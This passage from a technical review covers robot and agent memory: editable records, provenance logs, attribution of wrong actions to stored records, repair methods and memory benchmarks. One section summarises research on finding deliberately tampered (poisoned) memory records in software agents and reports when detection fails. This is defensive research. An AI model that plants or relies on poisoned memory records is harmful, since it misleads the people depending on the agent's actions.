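Xu and colleagues claim that their memory provides "an interpretable semantic account of the decision process". Their log helps separate planning errors from movement errors, but an account of the decision process would also have to show that the notes led to the choice of subtask. Comparing policies with and without notes can't show this for any particular decision.

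Readable memory can explain an action even when the records are wrong. If a robot goes to tray B because its notes wrongly name that tray, reading the notes reveals the mistake. Checking the records doesn't guarantee that they are true. Training raised the share of BetaMem's proposed records that satisfied the store's rules from 50.9% to 86.2%, but a record can satisfy those rules and still be false. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a checking model may also accept a mistake made by the model that wrote the record.

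A robot that retrieves a correct record and ignores it is a more serious problem, because the log looks the same as if the robot had used the record. The high-level model also receives the current image and may choose the next step from that alone. In MEM, the recent video can influence the arm in ways that aren't recorded in the notes, and in ActMem the hidden states can do so even when the words are fixed. So a person who can read the memory has a plausible explanation of what the robot did, but doesn't yet have a reason to believe it.

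### Editing a record and checking the effect

The best defence of readable memory is that a person can change a record and see whether the robot acts differently. In the tray task, a person could edit the notes just before the robot chooses a tray, while keeping the current observation and random seed fixed.

| Edit to the notes | Subtask if the policy uses the recorded tray |
|---|---|
| None: "The block came from tray A" | Return the block to A |
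| Change "tray A" to "tray B" | Return the block to B |
| Reword the sentence but keep its meaning | Return the block to A |
| Change an irrelevant sentence | Return the block to A |

In the designs by Xu and colleagues and by Sridhar and colleagues, the test can have two parts, because the low-level policy receives only the current input and the subtask. Researchers can first check whether the edit changes the subtask, without moving the robot. They can then give the arm each of the two subtasks and check where it goes. In MEM, they would also have to control for the recent video, and in ActMem for the hidden states.

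Editing text also avoids much of the trouble with spliced video. Changing "The block came from tray A" to "The block came from tray B" leaves an equally ordinary sentence, so the policy is less likely to malfunction just because the input looks strange. Someone who finds an error in the text can also correct it and check whether the robot's next choice improves.

So far, this reply rests more on what such memories make possible than on experimental results. Luo and colleagues' lookup rule followed edited records, but it was built to do so. Experiments by Torne and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, on learned planners that use notes, remove or omit whole parts of the memory. They show that notes can improve performance, but they don't test whether changing one fact redirects the robot.

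In BetaMem, a key's location may appear in the record of the key, in the record of someone putting it away and in a regularity about where it usually is. If a person edits one of these and the robot still goes to the old drawer, it may have relied on one of the others. The person would have to find out which records the query returned and change every one that mentions the drawer, including any attached image.

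## Tracing a wrong action back to a stored record

Suppose a user asks a household robot for the scissors, and the robot opens the left drawer because its memory still lists them there. Somebody moved them to the right drawer a day earlier, while the robot was in another room. *Beyond the Remembered World* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a system that relies on where it last saw each object looks for a cup on a pantry rack that is now empty. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that the robot memory DynaMem also keeps moved objects at their old locations until new observations justify removing them.

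To explain a wrong action, an investigator has to work backwards from it through whatever the system saved. This requires provenance, which is a record of where a stored item came from, how it changed and which decisions used it.

### What the log has to contain

| Time | Event | What the log needs |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | The robot sees the scissors in the left drawer and writes record 17 | The source image, the times of observation and writing, and the confidence |
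| Monday, 22:00 | A nightly summary adds record 31, "The scissors are kept in the left drawer" | A link showing that record 31 derives from record 17 |
| Tuesday, 15:00 | A person moves the scissors | Nothing, because the robot doesn't see it |
| Wednesday, 10:00 | The user asks for the scissors, and a search returns both records | The query and the exact versions returned |
| Wednesday, 10:00 | The planner chooses the left drawer | Its full input and output, the model version and the random seed |
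| Wednesday, 10:02 | The robot finds no scissors and marks record 17 as out of date | The new image and the time of the change |

Without the link between the two records, someone might correct record 17 but leave record 31 in place, and the robot could open the same drawer again on Thursday. The log also has to keep old versions of records. Otherwise, if the robot later overwrites the location, an investigator will find only the correct location, the right-hand drawer, and nothing to explain why the robot opened the left-hand one.

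Li (2026), in *Traceable World State*, presents a prototype that keeps this kind of history. It stores the robot's description of the world as numbered revisions. Each update $u$ includes its source, time and confidence, and applies only to the current revision $r$:

$$S_{r+1} = F(S_r, u), \qquad \text{base revision of } u = r.$$

If the planner records which revision of the memory it used, an investigator can rebuild what the memory contained at that moment. On 103 simulated trajectories of a humanoid robot, replaying the updates reproduced the final state every time. Each log entry also contains a code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code, which makes later changes to an entry detectable. The prototype caught all 412 corruptions that Li introduced and used 1.72% more storage than a plain log. It can't detect that someone has replaced the entire log unless a trusted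 copy of the final code is kept elsewhere.

This replay rebuilds the memory but doesn't show whether the planner relied on record 17. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing software agents, distinguishes what influenced an action from what supports it. A false record can cause an action without supporting it, and an accurate photograph can support an action that the robot would have taken without it. A log that links each action to every record that agrees with it therefore lists possible reasons for the action without showing which of them, if any, caused it.

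The last row of the table is also less certain than it looks. In *Memory Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), a Spot robot visited eight remembered places six times each with the remembered objects present, and six times each after researchers had removed them. At three of the places, a vision-language model missed a blue chair on all six visits while it was there, and the log was the same after the chair was removed. Repeated misses therefore can't show that a record is out of date. A person could see the chair, so saving the images along with the model's outputs would let an investigator check whether the object was there.

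An investigator needs access to rejected records, but the robot should stop retrieving them. In *HSGNav* (2026), after researchers had moved objects repeatedly, a navigation system succeeded 78.4% of the time when it removed rejected evidence and 60.8% when it kept that evidence. Storing rejected records in a separate archive would meet both needs.

Long logs are also hard to search. Wang, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?*, tested searches with 2,000 questions about the logs of software agents. They measured how often a search returned all the required evidence within 2,048 tokens. Dividing the logs by tool inputs and outputs instead of into fixed 512-token windows raised this rate by 19.07 percentage points, and following links between steps added another 4.55 points. Some of these links only mean that the same file name or identifier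 appears in two places, so they help an investigator find evidence but don't show that one step caused another.

### Running the decision again without one record

If the log contains the planner's full input, an investigator can remove record 17, keep everything else the same and run the decision again. This is leave-one-out attribution. Let $N$ be the set of records that the planner received, and $v(S)$ the probability that it chooses the left drawer when it has only the records in $S$. The influence of record $i$ is

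$$L_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

Like edits to a robot's history, this comparison needs several random seeds and a control that removes an irrelevant record. A single changed decision is weak evidence because Luo and colleagues found that tiny numerical changes to stored records can alter the outcome.

The test also depends on where the investigator removes the record. The investigator can remove it from the planner's input to test whether the planner used it, or remove it from the store and repeat the search to test the whole system. In the second case, another record may take its place in the search results.

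As with near-identical camera frames, leave-one-out fails when two records contain the same information. Suppose the planner opens the left drawer if it has either record 17 or record 31, and otherwise asks the user. Removing either record alone doesn't change the action, so both get a score of zero, although together they caused the mistake.

Shapley values, which Dwivedi and colleagues used for the units of a network, avoid this by taking a weighted average of what a record adds to every possible subset of the others. Here there are only two such subsets, one empty and one with the other record, and each has a weight of one half. Record 17 changes the decision when it is added to an empty memory but not when record 31 is already there:

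$$\phi_{17} = \tfrac12(1 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = \tfrac12.$$

Record 31 also gets one half, so the two records share the responsibility equally. But they would get the same values with a more cautious planner that opens the left drawer only if both records agree.

| Records given to the planner | Chance of the left drawer if either record is enough | Chance of the left drawer if both are needed |
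|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only record 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Only record 31 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Leave-one-out score of each record** | **0** | **1** |
| **Shapley value of each record** | **½** | **½** |

To prevent the mistake, someone repairing the first robot has to correct both records, while someone repairing the second can correct either one. The Shapley values don't distinguish these cases, so the results for the individual subsets are worth keeping.

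Testing every subset becomes impractical as the number of records grows. With $n$ records, leave-one-out takes $n$ re-runs, and exact Shapley values take $2^n - 1$ re-runs, not counting the original decision. Each number in the table applies to one random seed.

| Number of records | Remove each record | Remove each record and each pair | Test every subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | 36 | 255 |
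| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,048,575 |

For 20 records, one can estimate the values by adding them one at a time in random orders. One hundred orders take at most 1,901 re-runs. Removing records in pairs takes fewer re-runs and would reveal the problem with the scissors, but it would fail if a third record also named the left drawer.

Another option is to remove a whole group of related records. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026) replayed data from three households in which an illness changed people's routines twice, but discarded the robot's sightings from ten days of the first illness. The robot's performance then dropped by 44.5 points at the start of the second illness, compared with 29.2 when the sightings were kept, which suggests that they had helped. However, the uncertainty of ±23.1 points is larger than the difference, and most of the change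 came from one household.

Removing a record doesn't show what the robot would have done with a correct one. *StateWise* (2026) compared what happened in 150 cases when a single record was correct, corrupted or missing, with everything else kept fixed. Removing the corrupted record reduced harm but left the agent without information it needed for the task. In the scissors example, an investigator should therefore also change both records to "right drawer" and check whether the planner chooses that drawer.

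### Finding tampered records in software agents

In *MemAudit*, Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026) applied leave-one-out attribution to software agents with tampered memories, using question-answering and online shopping tasks. For each harmful outcome, the researchers removed one retrieved record at a time, reran the agent and checked whether the harm disappeared.

They combined this score with a second that measures how much a record contradicts others on similar subjects. They then removed the records with the highest combined scores and repeated the tasks. The table gives the rate of harmful outcomes for agents using the language model GPT-4o.

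| Treatment of the memory | Questions | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 83.3% |
| Remove random records | 74.0% | 87.3% |
| Use only leave-one-out scores | 32.0% | 48.3% |
| Use only contradiction scores | 46.0% | 47.2% |
| Use both | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Leave-one-out found some of the responsible records but missed enough to leave many harmful outcomes. The perfect result also depends on how much weight leave-one-out gets when the scores are combined. The rate for questions was 0% with a weight of 0.6, but 34% with 0.4 and 29% with 0.8. An investigator who had to choose the weight for a new system might therefore do much worse. For another model, DeepSeek, the paper gives both 10% and 0% for what appears to be the same test.

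The method broke down when there were more tampered records. For questions, it worked when they made up 20% of the memory, but at 25% the harmful rate was still 60% after the repair. For shopping, the harmful rate after the repair rose from 0% to 86.7% when the share of tampered records increased from 15% to 24%. Tan and colleagues explain that the tampered records now supported one another, so removing one had little effect and they no longer stood out as contradictions. This is the same redundancy as with the two scissors records, and a robot that regularly writes summaries of its own observations can produce it without any tampering.

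### Repairing what followed from a bad record

After an investigator finds a bad record, other records and plans may still depend on it. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for repairing these in software agents. At each step, the agent logs the records and earlier steps it used and the records it produced. The method follows these links forward from the bad record, so it doesn't count a step as affected just because it came later.

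It then keeps anything with independent support, deletes the bad record and re-runs the affected steps that matter for the answer. It can also quarantine an unsupported derived record, which keeps it available for auditing but stops the agent from using it.

The researchers tested this method on 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support, each with one to three faulty records. After the repair, the agent answered correctly in 85.3% of cases, compared with 77.3% when a language model planned the repair. The method also needed 41.8% fewer calls to the language model. When all the retrieved records were deleted, the agent answered correctly in 34.0% of cases. In a second set of 50 cases, mostly with several faulty records, the method succeeded in 68.0%.

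However, the correct answer often didn't last. When the researchers repeated the last request using the repaired memory, 26.6% of the successful cases failed again, compared with 12.1% for repairs planned by a language model. The failure rate was 78.1% for out-of-date records, the kind that sent the robot to the wrong drawer. Re-running nearly everything reduced the overall rate to 7.1% but took about four times as many calls.

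The test for independent support may be too lenient for a case like the scissors. The method keeps a derived record if even one of its sources has not been identified as faulty. If record 31 also cited a sighting from last week, the method would keep it, even though that sighting is also out of date. In the 150 cases, 141 of 143 potentially affected derived records had such support, and the method quarantined none.

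The method also needs a list of the faulty records to start with. An investigator could find them using leave-one-out or Shapley values, then use the logged links to plan the repair.

### Records that were true when written

Record 17 was correct on Monday, so checking it against its source image would not reveal a mistake. The problem is harder when something else that the record depends on changes. Suppose the robot has recorded that the scissors are in a sewing box and that the box is in the left drawer, and concludes that the scissors are in that drawer. Later it sees the box on a table. It updates the box's location, but this observation doesn't show the scissors.

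Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, study this problem in software agents that publish packages and other items. An item passes verification only if it and everything it depends on pass. For version $v$ of an item at time $t$,

$$\mathrm{pass}_t(v) = \mathrm{own}_t(v) \wedge \bigwedge_{u:\,v \to u} \mathrm{pass}_t(u),$$

where $\mathrm{own}_t(v)$ is true if the item itself has no fault, and the arrows point to the items it depends on. If someone withdraws a signing key, every package that relies on the key stops passing, but the announcement names only the key.

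The Tether system saves these dependencies when it writes a verdict. Before the agent reads a verdict, Tether checks the whole store for failures in anything the verdict depends on, directly or through other items. If it finds one, it changes "passed" to "unknown", and the agent can verify the item again.

In long simulated conversations, an agent with an ordinary memory that stored facts separately published 62% of the items that had failed because of a dependency. With Tether, the agent published 0.3% of them and made 37% fewer verification calls than an agent that checked everything. Resetting all the verdicts after any failure was equally safe but took 32% more checks than Tether.

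These results depend on recording the dependencies correctly. When the dependencies appeared in conversations separately from the verdicts, the agent with Tether published 9.4% to 22.1% of such items. In the sewing-box example, the robot would have to save the link between the scissors and the box when it concludes where the scissors are. Working out the link after the mistake would be much less reliable.

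### Where robots differ

A text agent can often repeat a failed task from the beginning. An investigator can also rerun a robot's planning decision from its saved input, but cannot repeat what followed in the kitchen, because the drawer is now open and people may have moved other objects. A simulator can restore the earlier scene, but only the parts it models.

Repairing memory doesn't undo a physical action. If the robot breaks a glass while opening the wrong drawer, correcting record 17 won't restore the glass. *MemTX* (2026), a system for software agents, logs actions that it can't reverse and tries to compensate for the others. A robot can close the drawer, but it can only clean up the broken glass. Checking an old record before a risky movement would therefore be safer than relying on repairing the memory afterwards.

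Checking is also harder for a robot. Tether's verification tool always gives the right answer in the simulated tests. A robot may have to drive to another room to check, and its vision system can still miss the object, as the Spot experiment shows.

All these methods also assume that memory consists of separate records. In MEM, removing a note would leave the recent video in place, and a recurrent state has no individual record to remove.

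### Do robot benchmarks test this?

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. By its count, 88 address auditing, which it defines as reconstructing which records justified an action, and 27 offer some form of rollback. None of the embodied benchmarks it covers scores whether a physical error can be traced to the stored belief that caused it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also found that no software-agent benchmark in their catalogue tests the complete chain of provenance.

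Newer benchmarks come closer to tracing wrong actions back to stored records. EmbodiedMemory-Bench, by Liang and colleagues, includes an Error Recurrence Rate, which Liu and colleagues also use to evaluate BetaMem. It counts cases in which a robot goes to an object's old location before reaching the new one, or repeats an interaction that has already failed. The evaluator identifies these cases from the robot's actions and from notes about the episode. The rate doesn't show whether an old record caused the action. A robot with no record of the scissors might still open the left drawer because that is a sensible place to look. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues measures task success and the amount of computation used, so it doesn't identify the cause either.

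Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, use a simpler world where deaths are easier to connect to records. Their agent crosses an eight-by-eight grid, and its memory holds one record per square of whether that square is safe. Some squares then change. With GPT-4o, the agent died in 28.0% of runs without memory and 74.4% with the outdated records, even though it also received an accurate description of the current grid. When the model first removed records that contradicted this description, the death rate fell to 31.6%.

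Outdated memory clearly caused many of these deaths, but an agent that steps into a hole marked as safe might have died there even without the record. To attribute a particular death to the record, one would have to repeat the agent's decision with the record removed or corrected.

Zhang and colleagues connected success to a specific part of a robot's memory by repairing Mem-0's anchor. However, the anchor is an encoded image, and they distinguish their experiment from work that attributes text agents' failures to stored records. None of these newer studies scores the attribution that Ding and colleagues found missing.

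### Recording duties

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots in 2017. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously save sensor data and relevant internal state data. IEEE 7001, a technical standard for autonomous systems, sets out levels of transparency for different groups, including users and accident investigators.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Not every household robot counts as high-risk. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use, but for most systems the Act doesn't list what each entry must contain. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

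A log of camera images and motor commands would show that the robot opened the left drawer and didn't find the scissors. It might not show that the planner had received records 17 and 31, or that one was derived from the other. The manufacturer would have to log memory operations as well to capture that. Even then, an investigator would need to re-run the decision to find out whether those records affected the robot's choice.

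If a robot's memory consists of numbers, the recorder would have to save those numbers. This is feasible for a small memory like Mem-0's. Saving all of it twice a second would produce about 0.9 gigabytes an hour, and less if the recorder stored only the changes. An investigator couldn't read the robot's reasons from this file, but could load it back into the policy and test how the action changes with a different memory.

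## What robot memory benchmarks measure

Most published numbers on robot memory come from benchmarks, although these don't trace actions to particular records. They produce three kinds of score.

| Score | What a high score establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Success over a whole episode | Information about the past affected the robot's actions, provided that nobody could do the task without it | Which remembered event mattered, and whether every choice along the way was right |
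| Answers to questions about the past | The system can recover the facts that the questions cover | Whether the robot would act on those facts |
| Tests of single memory functions | The system can do one specific thing, such as keep two similar mugs apart | Whether it still does so when a task needs several functions at once |

Many robot benchmarks don't require memory. Dai and colleagues point out that policies acting on the current observation alone do well on most of them. The ten tasks of LIBERO-Long take many steps, but according to Chen and colleagues, everything the robot needs stays visible throughout. Success on such tasks isn't evidence that a robot remembers anything. The audit of Mem-0 found that even when a task requires memory, a robot can finish it while choosing unreliably along the way.

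### Success in manipulation tasks

In September 2026, *SimpleMemVLA* reported results on four simulated manipulation benchmarks that require memory: Chen and colleagues' RMBench, Dai and colleagues' RoboMME, MIKASA-Robo, and the benchmark from *RoboMemArena* (2026). The SimpleMemVLA model, which reads up to a minute of past video, had the highest average in each comparison.

| Benchmark | Tasks scored | Example of what the robot must remember | SimpleMemVLA | Best earlier VLA in the comparison |
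|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMBench | 9 | How its earlier attempts to arrange some blocks turned out | 94.0% | 83.0% |
| RoboMME | 16 | Which container hides a cube after the containers swap places | 88.3% | 44.5% |
| MIKASA-Robo | 5 | The colour of a cube that has disappeared | 74.0% | 44.4% |
| RoboMemArena | 26 | How often it has repeated an action | 63.6% | 46.2% |

Chen and colleagues counted how many past observations each RMBench task needs. They listed the decisions at which the current observation allows more than one action, found the past observations that settle each decision, and discarded duplicates. Five tasks need one past observation and four need more. This count doesn't measure difficulty. SimpleMemVLA averaged 91.6% on the tasks that need one observation and 97.0% on those that need more, and its lowest score, 65%, was on a task that needs only one.

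A low score on a memory task may also have little to do with how a policy stores the past. Chen and colleagues' own policy, Mem-0, averaged 42.0%, and they found that the main bottleneck was detecting when a subtask had ended. Mem-0 adds a subtask to its list only after detecting its end, so if it misses the end of a button press, it leaves the press off the list and the resulting wrong count looks like forgetting.

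MIKASA-Robo has 32 tasks, which its designers tailored largely to reinforcement learning. In its RememberColor tasks, the robot chooses from three, five or nine cubes. SimpleMemVLA succeeded in 71%, 58% and 59% of trials, but guessing is much easier with three cubes than with nine. Suppose the robot remembers the colour in a share $p$ of trials, guesses among $n$ cubes in the rest, and never fumbles. Its success rate is then

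$$s = p + \frac{1-p}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad p = \frac{ns - 1}{n - 1}.$$

This gives about 57%, 48% and 54%, so the robot may remember the colour about equally well in all three versions. The estimate counts every fumble as forgetting. Fumbles probably lower the scores, since one policy in the comparison scored 6% with nine cubes, below the 11% expected from guessing.

Scores for the same task can differ greatly between papers. When tested on remembering colours, with five colours in the task, SimpleMemVLA scored 58%, μVLA scored 93% in its own tests, and the policy that Luo and colleagues studied scored 23.5%. SimpleMemVLA leads its own comparison table, but the table omits μVLA's result, so it does not show that SimpleMemVLA is the best policy at this task.

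RoboMemArena groups its tasks under Transferring, Occlusion, Counting and Sequence, and pairs them with tests on physical robots. Average scores again hide large differences between task groups. SimpleMemVLA has the highest success rates on Occlusion (64.3%) and Counting (71.4%), but it reaches only 35.8% on Transferring, compared with 63.8% for a policy that receives evenly sampled past frames. A newer benchmark, VMBench, focuses on details that are visible only briefly and hard to put into words. In some of the nine tasks that *MomentMem* (2026) describes, the robot has to reveal the evidence itself, for example by opening drawers.

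### Separating memory errors from motor errors

A robot that uncovers the wrong cube may have forgotten where the right one was, or its arm may have missed. RoboMME offers a way to estimate how much each problem contributes to failures. It has four suites of four tasks each. In Counting, the robot repeats an action a set number of times. In Permanence, it keeps track of hidden cubes. In Reference, it identifies an object that someone highlighted or handled earlier. In Imitation, it copies a movement from a video.

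Dai and colleagues built 14 versions of the VLA π0.5 with different kinds of memory. Some received past frames, some had a recurrent state, and others received written subgoals from a separate model. The table shows one of the best versions of each kind, along with two "oracle" versions that received correct subgoals.

| Policy | Counting | Permanence | Reference | Imitation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
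| π0.5 without memory | 28.8% | 17.0% | 17.2% | 8.8% | 17.9% |
| Recurrent state | 36.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% | 10.8% | 22.3% |
| Subgoals from a model, with image coordinates | 38.0% | 39.3% | 31.6% | 21.9% | 32.7% |
| Evenly sampled past frames | 65.2% | 25.1% | 36.3% | 51.4% | 44.5% |
| Oracle: correct subgoals in words | 82.6% | 21.6% | 32.3% | 61.9% | 49.6% |
| Oracle: correct subgoals with coordinates | 83.9% | 93.3% | 95.2% | 64.0% | 84.1% |
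| SimpleMemVLA | 91.5% | 96.0% | 82.5% | 83.0% | 88.3% |
| Human | 88.5% | 91% | 93% | 89.5% | 90.5% |

Past frames helped most with counting and imitation, while subgoals with coordinates worked better for hidden cubes. These results alone don't show why the robots failed, but the oracle rows help because they give correct subgoals to the policy that moves the arm, so it doesn't depend on another model's memory. With coordinates, correct subgoals raised the average success rate from 32.7% to 84.1%. Wrong subgoals therefore account for about 51 percentage points, although some of them may come from misreading the current image rather than faulty memory. The remaining 16 points are failures that correct subgoals did not prevent, many of them presumably in the movement.

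The two oracle rows differ most on Permanence, where correct subgoals given only in words scored 21.6%. Identical covers are hard to tell apart in words, so the arm also needs the position. Those failures came from correct information being in a form the arm could not use, rather than from forgetting or clumsy movement.

The share of failures caused by memory rather than movement also varies by task. *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies* reports results for each task with an oracle that supplies correct subgoals. With the oracle, the robot succeeded 99.2% of the time at finding a cube under containers that had swapped places, so a lower score on that task mostly reflects wrong subgoals. It succeeded only 15.6% of the time at inserting a peg as shown in a video, so a better memory for subgoals would hardly have helped.

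However, the oracle row shows the upper limit for only one arm policy. SimpleMemVLA beat it by 19 points on Imitation, where it trains its own action head and isn't limited to what a subgoal can express. SimpleMemVLA also scored 63.6% on RoboMemArena, well above the 46.1% scored by that benchmark's oracle. The human row averages 90.5%, so the recordings evidently contain enough information for most of the tasks, and a robot at 88.3% has little left to gain on this measure.

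Logging what the robot remembered separates the errors more directly. SimpleARM, the system in *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies*, averaged 67.2% on RoboMME by keeping explicit counts, object identities and routes. When it had to swing a cube a set number of times, it succeeded in 82 of the 88 episodes where its count was exact and in none of the 17 where its count was too low. The six failures with an exact count must have had another cause. Removing the count lowered success on this task by 62 points, but made no difference on tasks where SimpleARM kept a count and never consulted it.

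Such logs don't always show whether a failure came from memory or from handling. In one task with hidden cubes, SimpleARM had marked all its object tracks as valid in 25 of 27 failures. It may have confused two cubes, or it may have identified the right one and then mishandled it.

Some tasks also test skills that "memory" describes poorly. In StopCube, the robot must press a button exactly when a moving cube reaches a target for a specified time, such as the third. SimpleARM never succeeded at this task. A policy that received only the latest 32 frames succeeded 41.3% of the time, close to the 42.0% success rate of a policy that received frames from the whole episode. This suggests that the task depends heavily on seeing recent motion in detail.

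A baseline labeled "no memory" may still have some, so the label needs checking. *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies* reports 32.7% for its baseline without memory, but that baseline's suite scores match those of the model that writes subgoals. Dai and colleagues let that model read its previous subgoals, which gives it a little memory. Plain π0.5 scored 17.9%.

### Recalling a fact and acting on it

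MeMoREval, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, goes further in removing motor errors. Its 53 tasks take place in an office, photography studio, home and clinic, all in the same simulator. During the experience phase, the robot follows a script and stores what it observes, such as somebody putting a mug in a cabinet, before anyone tells it what task it will have to do.

The robot starts the request phase with an empty context. It first answers questions, such as which cabinet contains the mug, and then plans actions, such as fetching it. It has to submit a complete plan, which the simulator carries out without returning new observations. The robot therefore can't make up for a poor memory by opening cabinets until it finds the mug.

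In a control run without memory, the agent solved 3 of the 53 tasks, so guessing rarely works. In a second control, the researchers gave it the relevant facts as text and it solved all 53, so neither planning nor movement held it back. With memory, its success fell between these limits and depended on the memory's form. The following averages are for the language model Gemini 3.7 Flash and cover five ways of organising the records.

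| What the memory keeps | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Text records | 39% |
| Text records and generated descriptions of images | 56% to 60% |
| Text records and camera frames | 70% |
| Text records, camera frames and a scene graph | 75% |

Longer descriptions helped only a little, probably because the model had to choose what to describe before the request arrived. The system archived every frame in the last two conditions, so most of the necessary details should still have been in the store. Many of the remaining failures probably arose when the agent searched the store or interpreted what it found. Frames beat the longest descriptions with GPT 5.6 Sol as the reader, but not with GLM 5.3 Flash.

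*MEMORA* also compares question answering with planning, using 45 hours of video that 18 people recorded in their own kitchens. The questions are multiple-choice and cover preferences, habits, routines and single events. Of the 2,763 questions, 551 have "information not available" as the correct answer, to catch systems that always guess. In the planning tasks, the system must write a plan for a particular person, such as how to prepare their breakfast. Of these tasks, 207 repeat something the person did on video, and 153 set a new goal.

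In the main comparison of answers, MEMORA was right 74.5% of the time and the best competing memory 54.0%. The comparison covers only the 1,122 questions that the language model missed without memory and that MEMORA answered. This filter favours MEMORA because it drops the questions MEMORA declined to answer but keeps those its competitors declined.

With the same language model, all the competing memories, including the one that had answered 54.0% of the questions, led to worse plans for new goals than no memory. *MEMORA* suggests that these memories retrieved long passages with irrelevant or conflicting details. Its own memory, which also stores general routines, scored 16.4% higher than the best alternative. A system can therefore recall many facts about the past and plan worse because of them. These scores come from comparing written plans with a reference, so they don't show whether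 a robot could carry out the plans.

### Testing one memory function at a time

*eMEM* (Rasheed and Kabtoul, 2026) takes its tests from experiments on human memory. Its benchmark, eMEM-Bench, contains 988 probes, grouped into eight paradigms, of a robot's memory in simulated homes.

| Paradigm | Question it addresses |
|---|---|
| False-memory lures | Does the system claim to remember something that merely fits with what it saw? |
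| Pattern separation | Can it keep similar memories apart? |
| Pattern completion | Can it recall a whole memory from a part? |
| Source monitoring | Can it tell where a memory came from? |
| Context-dependent retrieval | Does recall depend on the setting? |
| Long-horizon interference | Do other experiences disrupt a memory over time? |
| Serial position | Does recall depend on an item's place in a sequence? |
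| Retention curve | How does recall change as time passes? |

In a classic memory experiment, people study words such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", and many later recall the lure "sleep", which was not on the list. A robot would make a similar mistake if it claimed to have seen a kettle because it had seen a stove, a sink and a fridge.

Rasheed and Kabtoul's system stores observations with their meaning, place and time. It scored 80.8 on average, 19 points above a baseline that only retrieves relevant text. It also scored 16 to 20 points higher than a plain stream of timestamped memories on source monitoring, pattern separation and pattern completion.

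Some of the yes/no questions are about objects that appear only in other scenes. If every question were about an object that was present, a system that always answers yes would get a perfect score. With equal numbers of present and absent objects, it would get 50%.

Rasheed and Kabtoul argue that these paradigms make the results easier to interpret, because researchers know what each one reveals about human memory. That knowledge helps describe a robot's error but may not explain it. A database search may return a lure because it is the most similar record, while people may fall for the lure for a different reason. The probes also don't test whether a robot that can tell two mugs apart when answering a question would pick up the right one.

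EmbodiedMemory-Bench, by Liang and colleagues, tests one memory function at a time through the agent's actions. Each of its 2,554 episodes gives the agent a history, then a task that depends on one part of it. The agent has to find an object it saw in passing, follow an object that moved, avoid an action that failed, or apply a pattern from earlier corrections to a new object. For example, if it was corrected for not putting knives and spoons in a drawer, it should put a fork there too.

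| System | Seen in passing | Moved or changed | Failed action | Learned pattern | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 67.0% | 53.9% | 60.5% | 75.4% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 55.1% | 25.8% | 19.0% | 41.4% | 35.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini with TeleMem | 49.9% | 72.0% | 4.2% | 25.1% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini with Liang and colleagues' memory | 71.2% | 58.1% | 44.1% | 62.1% | 58.9% |

The memory system TeleMem shows why separate scores are useful. It raised GPT-5.4-mini's average score by only 2.5 points, but made the model far better at following changes and worse at everything else.

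The models without a memory system received the full history as text but only the latest image. Giving GPT-5.4-mini as many past images as would fit reduced its success rate on 800 episodes from 36.6% to 26.2%. SimpleMemVLA, in contrast, did best with its full video, but it had trained on demonstrations of its tasks and read at most a minute of video. GPT-5.4-mini had no such training and received about 206,000 tokens per episode.

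Liang and colleagues also sorted 400 of GPT-5.4-mini's failures by cause. In 61.3% of them, the failure began with an action that contradicted the model's history, such as going to an object's old location. After failed interactions, most errors came from reasoning, and errors in the action sequence were uncommon throughout. Like their Error Recurrence Rate, these labels are based on behaviour, so they don't show whether an outdated memory caused the action.

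### What the benchmarks assume

Most of these benchmarks simplify the problem by assuming that the evaluator knows the truth about the scene. Wang and colleagues check each action against the simulator's final state. They also take the robot's object detections from the simulator, so the robot never mislabels an object. Liang and colleagues ran automated checks, then inspected every episode by hand and rejected 143. MEMORA is a partial exception because its memory comes from real video processed by an imperfect vision model.

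Researchers can also reset a scene to the same state. When Wang and colleagues combine several tasks, they restore the simulator before each action request so that one plan can't affect the next. Most of MEMORA's tests don't need this because nobody executes the plans.

The histories in these benchmarks are short compared with the months a robot might spend in a home. MIKASA-Robo episodes average 72 steps in the version for VLAs, and RoboMME episodes average 481. MEMORA covers much more time, but only about two and a half hours per person, in at most 15 sessions.

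In most cases, it is also obvious when memory is needed. MeMoREval presents the request in an empty context, so the agent can consult only its memory. RoboMME also makes storing information easier, because the instruction can name the cube's colour before the robot has to track it. A robot at home has to notice for itself that its current view isn't enough, often without having known in advance what to store.

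Finally, the benchmarks rarely change the environment while the robot isn't observing it. In RoboMME, containers swap places during the episode, and in EmbodiedMemory-Bench, the history shows an object both before and after it moves. MeMoREval also moves objects, but only during the experience phase. None of the three covers an object, such as a pair of scissors, that somebody moves while the robot is in another room.

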